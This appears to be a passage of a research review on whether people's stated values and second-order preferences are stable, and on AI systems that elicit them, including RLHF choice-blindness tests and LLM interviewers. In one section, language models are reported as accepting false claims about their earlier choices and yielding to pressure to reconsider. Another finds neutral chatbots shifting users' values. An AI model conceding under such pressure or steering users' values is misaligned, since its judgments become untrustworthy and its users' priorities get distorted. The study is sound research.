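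This doesn't show that the wishes had lapsed. Frankfurt's unwilling addict always wants to be free of his craving but never succeeds. The successes are not conclusive either, because people rated their own traits, and someone who wants to be outgoing may start describing himself that way before anyone else notices a difference.

### The same patients, two days later

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the situation of an AI system that learns from people's choices. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the life years to be gained. There were five sessions, about 45 hours apart, each with 60 comparisons. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid responses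 in at least three sessions.

Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in a new order each time. In one, a patient had three children, a normal weight and two convictions for serious crimes, and had been having a drink a day. The other patient had no children, was obese, had no convictions and did not drink. The two were otherwise alike.

Keswani and colleagues calculated how often each person gave their more frequent answer to each comparison. On average, people gave a different answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favored one patient.

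The 20% rate on the hardest cases is more than half the rate that coin tossing would produce. Someone who saw a comparison six times and tossed a coin each time would depart from his usual choice only about 34% of the time on average, because whichever patient came up more often would count as his usual choice.

People's answers were less stable when a case was close by their own standards, as estimated from their other choices, and when they weighed more of the facts. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes are not just random noise. But noise would also produce the first pattern, since a small random shift can flip a choice between two patients who seem almost equally deserving.

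They also built a statistical model of each person's choices in each session and checked whether that person's models agreed across sessions. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. The 147 people whose answers and models both stayed steady tended to rely increasingly on the facts they considered most important. They may have been working out what they thought, as Hoeffler and Ariely's students did with the noises, or they may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts. Another 153 people had unsteady answers and unsteady models. AI models trained on an individual's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steady one.

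Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither. They think the answer depends on why the preference changed, which choices alone can't reveal, and they suggest asking people about their reasons and what they want the system to aim for. That would mean consulting second-order preferences, but the study offers little evidence about how steady those are. The 132 people who completed all five sessions described their strategies and ranked the eight facts by influence only once, at the end. Their rankings also covered how much each fact had influenced them, which may differ from how much they wanted it to.

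### Why averages look steadier than single answers

A kidney choice is a single answer, whereas a value score is usually an average of several. Averaging reduces noise, so value scores look steadier even if the attitudes behind them are not.

In 1910, the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown worked out how large this effect is. Suppose that each answer reflects a person's attitude plus some noise, and let *r*, the reliability of one item, be the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in attitude. When a researcher averages *k* items, the attitude part stays the same but the noise partly cancels, and its variance shrinks from 1 − *r* to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

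*r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*] = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.4 and ten items, the reliability is 4/4.6, or about 0.87. The table shows the correlation researchers would observe between two surveys if the underlying attitude had a true stability of 0.8, whatever the length of the scale. This correlation is the reliability multiplied by 0.8.

| Items averaged | Reliability | Observed correlation between surveys |
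|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The first and last rows describe the same attitudes, though a reader who saw only the last column might conclude that they are unstable in the first row and stable in the last.

The kidney choices look much more stable once they are averaged in the same way. If each person gives her usual answer to a hard case 80% of the time, and people are evenly divided over which answer that is, two answers from the same person agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.36. By the formula, an average of ten such choices would have a reliability of 0.85, compared with the correlation of 0.75 that Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite for value scores over six weeks. The estimate for the choices is generous, because ten different cases would not all draw on a single attitude,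 and the choices were repeated over a shorter interval. Still, the apparent advantage of values over moral choices could easily come from averaging.

However, the formula doesn't explain everything. In the Dutch panel, the number of items per value ranged from one to six. By the formula, if a single item had a reliability of 0.4, a six-item score would be twice as reliable, and its correlation over 12 years would be about twice as high. But stimulation, which Leijen and colleagues measured with the single item "an exciting life", had a 12-year correlation of 0.466, and universalism, measured with six items, had a correlation of 0.468. The two single-item values averaged 0.42, and the three values with four or more items averaged 0.47.

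The likely reason is that the formula assumes interchangeable items. The items for universalism include equality, wisdom and "a world of beauty", and a person can have a lasting view of each that is largely unrelated to their views of the others. Averaging the ratings cancels some of what is lasting in these views along with the noise. The length of a scale can therefore greatly affect how stable people seem, but the size of the effect has to be checked for each questionnaire.

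### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair test would compare first-order and second-order preferences in the same people, about the same subject and over the same interval. Each score would average the same number of items and use the same kind of answer, because a small change of mind can reverse a choice between two patients but move a rating on a seven-point scale by only a point. The questions would also have to be equally difficult. Keswani and colleagues picked cases on which people disagreed to varying degrees, whereas almost everyone agrees that it would be good to be kinder.

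Researchers could, for example, ask people ten times which of two meals they would rather eat, and ten times which they would like to be the kind of person to prefer. Participants would answer both sets again later the same day and again after six months. Changes within the day would be mostly noise, so the additional changes after six months would show how much each kind of preference had moved. Because answering a question can make people stick to their answer, another group should answer only at the end, to check whether the earlier questions had shifted people's views.

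None of these studies ran such a test, so they don't establish whether second-order preferences are more or less stable than first-order ones. They do make clear that an assistant shouldn't assume the answer to a short question is as stable as the score on a long questionnaire. If it asks a user once whether she wants to become someone who exercises, her answer is only as reliable as a single questionnaire item.

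Asking in several ways on several days and averaging the answers would help if the differences between them were noise. But a man who resolves every evening to get up early, and sees no point in it every morning, gives two steady answers at different times of day. Their average is a mild wish to get up early, which he never has.

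## Switched survey answers: people defending positions they did not take

Researchers usually test how firmly people hold a view by asking about it twice, as in the studies of values and kidney choices. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden instead ask once, secretly change the answer, hand it back and ask the person to explain it. Many people don't object, and some argue well for a position they rejected a few minutes earlier. The psychologists call this choice blindness.

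People naturally assume that someone who endorses a value and explains why held it before anyone asked. These experiments test that assumption, because the researcher knows what the person said first.

### How the switch works

In the original experiment, from 2005, people chose the more attractive of two women's faces. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but in 3 of 15 rounds used a card trick to give them the other photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the switches at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment ended. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they were holding, while others mentioned features it didn't have.

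Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, adapted the trick to moral opinions. They recruited 160 people who were walking through a park, and the procedure went as follows:

1. The volunteer rates 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree), on two pages attached to a clipboard.
2. A lightly glued slip on the first page carries some of the statements. When the volunteer folds that page back, the slip sticks to the clipboard and uncovers the opposite statements. The ratings stay where they were and now express the opposite view.
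3. The experimenter asks the volunteer to read three of the ratings aloud, including two that now belong to reversed statements. To prevent misunderstanding, the experimenter sums up each one ("so you do agree that…").
4. The volunteer explains the rating.
5. The experimenter asks increasingly direct questions about whether anything seemed odd, and finally reveals the trick.

For example, someone who had strongly agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden would now appear to strongly agree that it should be permitted.

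### General principles and concrete issues

About half of the volunteers rated general moral principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as e-mail surveillance. If people hold their principles more firmly than their opinions about particular cases, they should be quicker to notice a reversed principle. They weren't:

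| | General principles (81 people) | Concrete issues (79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed on the spot | 33.8% | 48.6% |
| Said afterward that something had felt wrong | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Accepted the reversal | 55.6% | 50.0% |

Overall, 69% of the volunteers accepted at least one of their two reversals. The difference between the columns came mainly from politically active volunteers, who caught more reversals of issues than of principles. Hall and colleagues found no difference in on-the-spot detection once they allowed for this, so the columns are not good evidence that principles are weaker, either. The wording may also have mattered, because reversing the principle about integrity and welfare swaps the two halves of a comparison, which is easier to misread than a change from "forbidden" to "permitted."

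A moral principle is close to an endorsed commitment, but it is not a second-order preference. None of these experiments switched a person's answer about what she would like to want, so they are evidence about second-order preferences only by analogy. The analogy gives no reason to expect more abstract views to be firmer.

Indifference doesn't explain the results well. When people missed a reversal, their original rating was on average 4.4 points away from the reversed one on the 9-point scale. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their rating was extreme, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had chosen either end of the scale. Volunteers who said they had strong moral opinions in general caught no more reversals than anyone else.

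The explanations people gave for reversed ratings were also convincing. Three raters read transcripts and estimated each speaker's position without knowing which answers the experimenters had switched. Their estimates correlated at 0.71 with the reversed rating when the speaker had accepted the switch, and at 0.59 with the speaker's own rating when the answer was genuine. More than half of the volunteers (53%) argued unequivocally against their original view at least once.

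### Minutes later and a week later

The experimenters in the park revealed the trick straight away, so they couldn't tell whether the new positions would last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. In two experiments at Lund, 140 and 232 participants rated political proposals on a tablet by marking a line from 0 to 100. The tablet then displayed four of the answers, two of which it had moved across the midpoint. Half the participants only read each answer aloud and confirmed it, while the others also gave their reasons. Anyone could change an answer by pressing a button.

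Participants corrected about half of the switched answers (48% in the first experiment and 50% in the second). They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The table shows how far their ratings had moved from the original toward the false one on proposals where they had accepted the switch. The figures are rounded estimates from both experiments combined.

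| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only confirmed the answer | 20 points | 10 points |
| Also gave reasons | 30 points | 20 points |

In the first experiment, 73% of the switched answers that participants accepted were on the other side of the midpoint a few minutes later, and 41% still were after a week. The rate was about 12% for answers the tablet had not switched.

However, people who accepted a switch had been less confident about their original answers than people who caught it, so they might have drifted further anyway. Because the answers to switch were chosen at random, it is safer to compare all the switched answers, corrected or not, with the answers left alone. By this measure, switching an answer moved later ratings by 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and by 5 to 7 points after a week. This effect is smaller, but it persisted even though participants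 saw the false answer only once and then went back to their usual friends and newspapers.

The extra effect of giving reasons is less certain. People who had to give reasons corrected about ten percentage points more of the switches, perhaps because they discovered that they had no reasons to give, so those who still accepted a switch may have had especially weakly held views. Strandberg and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation, since initial confidence did not predict how far people moved. But if the arguments were persuading people, those who talked for longer after accepting a switch might be expected to move further, and they didn't. Across all the switched answers, the effect of asking for reasons was only about 3 points and could be due to chance.

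Strandberg and colleagues don't regard the shift as irrational, because they think people partly infer their attitudes from what they have done, much as they infer other people's. A participant who remembers disagreeing somewhat, and then sees a form on which she agrees, has two pieces of evidence about her own opinion. She has no reason to suspect that the form was altered, so she settles on a view between the two answers.

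Other studies differ on how far the effect extends. During a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013) switched people's answers about issues that divided the two main coalitions, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. In Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no change in how people intended to vote, and people were less confident in switched answers even when they hadn't noticed the switch. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for the moment. In a study of faces, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 2014) found that people came to like a face more when they wrongly believed they had chosen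 it. According to Strandberg and colleagues, this increase was gone a week later.

### Giving reasons for a genuine preference

Giving reasons can also change a preference when nobody has switched the answers. In the 1990s, the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Students who first had to write down why they liked or disliked each poster were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster over a reproduction of a famous painting. They were also less satisfied with their choice when the researchers called a few weeks later. In an earlier experiment, students who analyzed why they liked or disliked several jams gave ratings that agreed less with expert tasters' ratings than other students' did.

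Wilson proposes that people look for reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit them. It is easier to say why a joke is funny than why a painting is pleasant to live with. The students' dissatisfaction suggests that their reasons led them away from posters they would have gone on liking. If they had only thought more carefully, they should have been at least as happy with their posters.

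The reasons people give for a choice may also have little to do with what caused it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choice by differences in quality that didn't exist.

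### Noticing and keeping quiet

A person who doesn't object to a switch may still have noticed it. To check for this, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 participants chose the more beautiful of two photographs 30 times. On 8 of those occasions, the computer then displayed the other photograph as their choice, and they looked at it for five seconds and explained why they had picked it.

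Participants reported 56% of the switches as they happened. After the researchers explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, participants identified 84% of the switched pairs and mistook about 3% of the others for switched ones. Their pupils had also widened at switched photographs they hadn't reported. Ten people never reported a switch, and nine of them said they had assumed the switching was part of the experiment. One was audibly surprised by the first two wrong photographs, then gave reasons for choosing them.

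Grassi and colleagues conclude that participants in such experiments are much less blind to their own choices than earlier researchers claimed. This is convincing for photographs on a screen, where people had plenty of time to look and there were eight switches. It is less clear for moral and political statements, because Hall and colleagues gave volunteers several chances to say they had noticed something, and counted a reversal as detected if they did. Strandberg's results are also harder to explain if participants noticed the switches but kept quiet, since people who know a displayed answer is wrong have little reason to move toward it a week later. They could still do so, because older role-playing experiments found that people can persuade themselves by arguing for a position they know they were assigned.

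Ordinary forgetting may explain some of what remains. A person who has just rated a dozen statements may not remember each rating, and it is reasonable to trust a completed form over a faint memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it, and researchers then switched some of their answers. Those who accepted a switch tended to report later that they remembered the event as the false answer described it. They had still seen the film, and in the same way, accepting a reversed opinion doesn't show that a person never had the original one.

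### Judging answers from an AI system

Wu applied the method to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two AI answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers like those they chose. Fifty online participants made 20 such choices each. On four of the choices, the next page showed participants the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it.

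Participants objected to only 9% of the switches, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus to explain why people call him the "morning star". The switched answer claimed that Lucifer *was* a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

But not all of the other 91% were cases of this kind. Wu had AI models compare each justification with both answers, and checked their classifications. Only 21% of the justifications drew on the switched answer, and 35.5% were too vague to classify. Another 34.5% fitted the participant's original answer, so some trace of the real choice remained even though the participant did not object. Nine people who never objected described the switch in a questionnaire afterward. These results look more like those of Grassi and colleagues than the headline figure suggests. But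 Wu points out that a developer who records only people's responses cannot tell whether they missed a switch or noticed it and kept quiet.

Using AI models as judges wouldn't remove the problem. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had just rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. But the models could check the claim against their original reasons, which were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1, one of the nine, went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to 51.7%. In another test, Wu described the models' choices correctly but urged them to reconsider, and most gave in in the great majority of cases.

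*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, a 2025 study of language models, found something like a sense of ownership.

A model tended to stick with an earlier answer when the prompt showed it as the model's own, but the study found no such tendency when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model.

### Choosing without any deception

If believing that one chose something can change a preference, the act of choosing might do so by itself. Many psychologists have thought so, but the evidence has a weakness, because a choice can also reveal a preference that an earlier rating missed. Suppose a woman slightly prefers one of two paintings but gives them the same rating. She then chooses the one she prefers, and rates it higher the next time. Her choice seems to have changed her preference, although she already preferred that painting.

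Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, avoided this problem by deciding at random what people would choose, without deceiving them. Their preregistered experiment used lotteries with real payoffs. Suppose the original lottery is a 50% chance of £10. Some participants first compare it with a 50% chance of £8, so they choose it. Others compare it with a 50% chance of £12, so they reject it. These choices show only that people prefer more money to less. Everyone then chooses between the original lottery and a new option that is neither clearly better nor clearly worse, such as a certain £4. If choosing something makes people like it more, those who first chose the original lottery should now choose it more often than those who rejected it.

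In a large sample from the British public, people chose the lottery almost equally often whether they had previously chosen or rejected it. This is good evidence against the idea that any choice, however trivial, affects later preferences.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic's result doesn't contradict the political experiments, because their participants learned nothing about themselves. Someone who takes £10 over £8 can't infer that she is fond of that lottery, but someone who sees that she apparently supports a policy learns something surprising about her opinion. Their study also left out first choices that involve a real trade-off, the kind that settled preferences fastest among Hoeffler and Ariely's students. And a lottery's odds and prizes are exact, so they leave less room for interpretation than a question about schools or surveillance.

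### What sincere reasons can establish

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she wants to care less about her career, and gives three good reasons. Her reasons make the wish understandable and may be worth acting on, but they don't show that she had it before the assistant asked. People in these experiments gave equally good reasons for views they had rejected minutes before, and at least some of them did so sincerely.

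They also don't show that it didn't. Strandberg's participants caught half of the switches, and their unswitched answers barely changed in a week, so most of them evidently had political opinions of some kind. In the second experiment, their confidence in an answer averaged 77 out of 100 when they corrected the switch and 58 when they accepted it. So the assistant would learn more by asking how sure she is of this wish than by asking for a fourth reason.

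The danger is greatest when an assistant keeps its own summary of what a user values. Switching a survey answer with a glued slip of paper is sometimes enough to give someone a view she didn't hold. If the summary wrongly records that a user wants to put her career first, she may accept it, explain it and move some way toward it. When the assistant checks again a week later, her answer may match the summary, and the error will look like a stable preference. Her own words from before the summary existed would be better evidence than her agreement with it.

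## Systems that ask people what they want to want

Several AI systems already try to serve people's ideals and values rather than their clicks. One recommender predicted what readers would ideally like to read. More recent systems have a language model interview the user and write up what she seems to care about. Any of these systems might find a value the person already held or help her form it, and it is hard to tell afterward which happened.

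### A recommender for ideal preferences

Social media feeds mostly learn from users' behavior. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) cites a simplified scoring formula that gives a predicted like 1 point, a comment 3 and a share 10. A post that a user has a 5% chance of sharing (0.5 points) therefore outranks one she has a 30% chance of liking (0.3 points). The formula also adds points for time spent and deducts them for clickbait, but it has no term for what she would like to want. Brown argues that such feeds frustrate users' second-order desires.

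Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built a recommender that targets ideal preferences. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. Participants rated how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. They also rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read it.

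The researchers then chose ten articles, favoring those whose actual and ideal ratings diverged. For each article, they trained one model to predict a person's actual rating and another to predict the ideal rating. The models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Their only inputs were the person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42 articles.

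In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave read-now and save-for-later ratings for those 42 articles, but nobody asked them about their ideals. The system then recommended one of the ten remaining articles. Depending on the group, it recommended the article that the models predicted the participant would most *actually* want to read, the one they would most *ideally* want to read, or a random one. The two models often had the same top article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the top articles differed. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

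Everyone had to read the recommended article, including those who would have preferred not to. Except in the first and last rows, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale:

| | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
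| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

So people enjoyed the ideal-preference articles less but thought they had gained more from them. The first row understates how unappealing these articles were, because the alternative was a random article from the same ten. Sixty percent of the people with an ideal-preference recommendation preferred the random article.

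Khambatta and colleagues conclude that users would be better off if recommenders learned what each person was striving for. But their experiment doesn't show that serving a second-order preference caused the benefit, since someone can feel better off because finance tips were useful, without wishing to be more interested in finance. People also gave these ratings right after reading a single article, so it is unknown whether they would still be glad of such a feed after a month.

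The ideals were also less personal than the conclusion suggests. In the training data, giving everyone the article with the highest average ideal rating would have produced an average of 65.1, and personalizing the choice raised this only to 68.3. Personalizing for actual preferences raised their average rating more, from 52.5 to 59.1. Better models might find larger differences between people's ideals, but much of the basis for this model's recommendations seems to have been a shared idea of worthwhile reading.

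Nobody asked the participants in the main experiment about their ideals, so the system couldn't have given them an ideal by asking. The drawback is that it inferred their ideals from a pattern in the answers of 898 other people. Before those people saw a particular article, they can hardly have had a view on whether they would ideally read it. Some may have worked out an answer from an older wish, such as to be better informed, and others may have taken "ideally" to mean "if I had more time".

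### Describing a feed in words

Since 2023, language models have made it possible to rank posts by almost any description a user can write. According to *The Ranking Effect* (2025), Kolluri and colleagues let users re-rank their feeds in real time by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that re-ranks posts from people's X timelines by the values most important to them. It also describes an experiment that tested whether 141 users could tell which of two feeds reflected a given value.

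Feeds that follow people's stated preferences can differ greatly from feeds that maximize engagement. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults curated their own news feeds. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, so the participants must have tended to move down what the engagement ranking moved up. They also said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. Engagement data alone can't settle whether they fell short of an ideal they held or gave the respectable answer.

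Asking people can reveal things that their behavior doesn't. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that guesses by members of the film site MovieLens about how they would rate a film predicted their later ratings better than all the site's machine signals combined. But these guesses forecast first-order preferences, and someone can correctly expect to enjoy a film and still wish she didn't enjoy it.

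In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 interview people about the feed they wanted. All 400 participants first wrote their own description of a feed. Half then answered GPT-5's questions about the feed's purpose and topics, and the tone and qualities its posts should have. The other half wrote a second description using written guidance on the same subjects. The system built a feed from each description, using up to 20,000 stored posts from the social network Bluesky, and participants compared their two feeds side by side.

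Of the people GPT-5 had interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the feed from their own description, and 23% had no preference. In the other group, 33% preferred the second feed and 28% preferred the first. The written guidance covered the same topics as the interview, so the interview's questions and examples seem to have caused the difference.

Some of those questions clearly uncovered preferences people already had. One participant obviously knew which sports he liked, but he had asked for scores and highlights without naming any, and his first feed was mostly about soccer. When GPT-5 asked which leagues he followed, he named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, and he much preferred the resulting feed.

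Other answers look more like products of the interview. One person had asked for unbiased, well-sourced news. The resulting description specified an American focus and a non-alarmist tone, with a preference for political updates of two to four sentences and penalties for excessive emojis and long runs of statistics. This person probably didn't have views on all of that before the interview. Popowski and colleagues report that participants frequently repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and sometimes copied and pasted them.

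The interview also seems to have changed how people judged posts. Everyone wrote the first description before the groups split, so the first feeds should have been about equally good in both. Yet people who were interviewed rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did. Seeing a better feed alongside it might explain this, but not why they also tended to rate the posts in their *second* feed lower than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more demanding. If so, a comparison after the interview can't fully separate the improvement in the feed from the change in people's standards.

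Popowski and colleagues accept that people often construct their preferences during such an interview. They recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting users mark answers as tentative. This is sensible because their participants sometimes answered questions they didn't much care about, and a system can easily rely too heavily on such answers.

### A conversation that becomes a reward model

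Developers often train an AI system with a reward model, which scores the system's behavior so that training can favor what scores well. A reward model usually combines the judgments of many people, but Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, build one for each person from a conversation. They cite the evidence that people construct their preferences, and take it as a reason to help people reflect before recording what they want.

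In their first study, participants watched a blue agent move around a small grid where four agents each owned an orchard. The blue agent could pick apples, including other agents' apples, and collect garbage. Participants decided whether it was behaving "respectfully". The procedure was as follows:

1. The system groups recordings of the agent by similarity and shows the participant a typical one from each group.
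2. The participant says whether the behavior is respectful, and why.
3. A language model (GPT-3.5) guesses which features the participant is relying on and suggests others to consider.
4. The participant responds. If her idea of respect has changed, she goes back and reviews her earlier answers.
5. The system asks about the recording it is least sure how to classify.
6. The language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to classify new recordings.

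To find the recording for step 5, the system calculates each recording's uncertainty as 1 − |*p* − *q*|, where *p* and *q* are the language model's probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful". If these are 90% and 10%, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If they are 55% and 45%, it is 0.9, so the system would ask about that recording first.

After the conversation, participants labeled 50 cases themselves. Blair and colleagues tested each model on 20 of these and used up to 30 to train ordinary neural networks for comparison. A second study used the same method for dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. The table gives the share of cases each model classified as the participant had. For the orchard study, this is the average of the model's accuracy on respectful and on disrespectful behavior, so guessing would give about 50%.

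| | Orchards (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, reasons and reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and reasons only | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The reflective dialogue helped in both studies, though the second is very small. The dialogue also needed only four or six examples from each person, while the networks used 30. But in the car dilemmas, a simple network trained on a person's verdicts did much better than a language model that had discussed the subject with that person.

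Participants disagreed widely about what counted as respectful. Together they relied on 12 features, and only two of them used exactly the same set. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. A single reward model would have served many of them badly, and the network trained on everyone's labels did no better than guessing.

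A definition of respect is a standard for judging behavior, and it needn't involve any wish about one's own desires. But it can still be unclear whether the definition came from the person or the system. In interviews afterward, several participants described revising their ideas in response to the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues write that these suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions, and they regard this as a benefit of reflection.

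However, it makes the accuracy figures hard to interpret, because participants labeled the test cases after the dialogue. Suppose the system asks a woman whether collecting garbage before apples is respectful. She hadn't thought of it, but she likes the idea and uses it when she labels the cases. A model given the dialogue will then predict her labels better than one without it, as if the dialogue had revealed a view she already held. The nine-point gain in the orchard study could therefore reflect discovery, influence or both.

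Having people label some cases before the dialogue would help show whether it changed their standard. If the dialogue also improved the model's predictions of those earlier labels, it would have put into words a standard people were already using. If it improved only the predictions of later labels, it would have taught people a new standard. They might prefer the new standard, but then the system should present it as advice they had accepted.

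### Judging which value is wiser

Blair's method keeps people's answers separate, whereas Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, combine different people's answers into a "moral graph" meant to guide a model that serves everyone. They work at the Meaning Alignment Institute and received support from OpenAI's program on democratic inputs to AI.

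Values here are policies of attention, as in Edelman's earlier work, and what a person attends to must matter in itself. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second concern reflects what she cherishes.

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people, representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One was how to get a 10-year-old to do his homework, and another was from a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion. A GPT-4 interviewer asked what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If a participant replied with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the interviewer asked what good thing the rule protects, when the participant had lived by that value, or what someone they admired would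 pay attention to.

GPT-4 then wrote a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to, and the participant could edit the card. For example, instead of "pro-choice", a card might describe helping the person make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

Of the steps in this procedure, asking people about times they lived by a value is the best check on whether they already held it. A father who remembers asking his son why he hated homework has at least some evidence that he cared about understanding the boy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people can fit old memories to a value they have just heard described.

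In the second-order step that follows, GPT-4 writes a story about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If a majority agrees, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against further concerns.

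Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm that lets votes build on one another. If one participant judges *A* wiser than *B* and another judges *D* wiser than *A*, the first vote also helps *D*, even though the first participant never compared *D* with anything. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle of judgments.

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. Many said they left with a better idea of what mattered to them. But as with the switched survey answers, endorsing a view afterward doesn't show that a person held it before.

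Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped the process would resist slogans and persuasion. They found that people whose first message sounded ideological were just as likely as others to say their values expressed what they cared about. This result is encouraging if the interviewer found the concern behind the slogan, but it would also occur if most people accept any thoughtful card they are given.

The comparisons of wisdom are even more vulnerable. GPT-4 writes each story so that the change seems like a plausible gain in wisdom, and people then vote on whether it was one. A good writer could probably make the opposite change sound wise too. In one story, a father might move from respecting his son's independence to providing structure, because he realizes that a 10-year-old can't yet manage his own time. In another, he might move the other way, because he realizes that his son will never learn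 to manage his time if someone else always does it.

Showing some participants the reversed story would test this, much as the reversed axioms did in the lottery experiments. If majorities approved of both directions, the arrow would mostly reflect which story GPT-4 had written. The near absence of cycles doesn't rule out this bias, because the graph would also be consistent if GPT-4's stories consistently presented the same values as wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories make their method susceptible to model bias, and suggest replacing them with real transitions from users' conversations.

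Even an unbiased vote would not express a second-order preference. A participant who agrees that the fictional father became wiser has judged one value better than another, but she hasn't said that she wants to live by the better one.

### The interviewer's share of the answer

These systems depend on the interviewer being a neutral helper. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a language model can talk through a dilemma without changing what people care about. Their 200 American participants wrote advice for three people facing real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values each time. For the second dilemma, some participants first talked it over for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. A control group read fixed text that the researchers had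 compiled from the same three models' considerations.

After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal interests, especially values such as achievement and power, than the control group did. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had nearly disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

The effect was small and brief, and the conversations were about other people's problems, so an interview about one's own values might work differently. But values usually change slowly, and here they shifted within minutes even though the models weren't trying to persuade anyone. A system that records a person's values at the end of a chat does so when any such effect is strongest. The record would then keep the shifted priorities after the person's own had returned to normal.

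Users are unlikely to notice an AI interviewer's influence. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated an AI interviewer as impartial, but Rahman and colleagues found that people's impressions of the models didn't predict whose values had changed. Developers might not notice either. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) reports that research on automated interviews has mostly evaluated their output. An interviewer can draw out long, informative answers and still influence what they contain.

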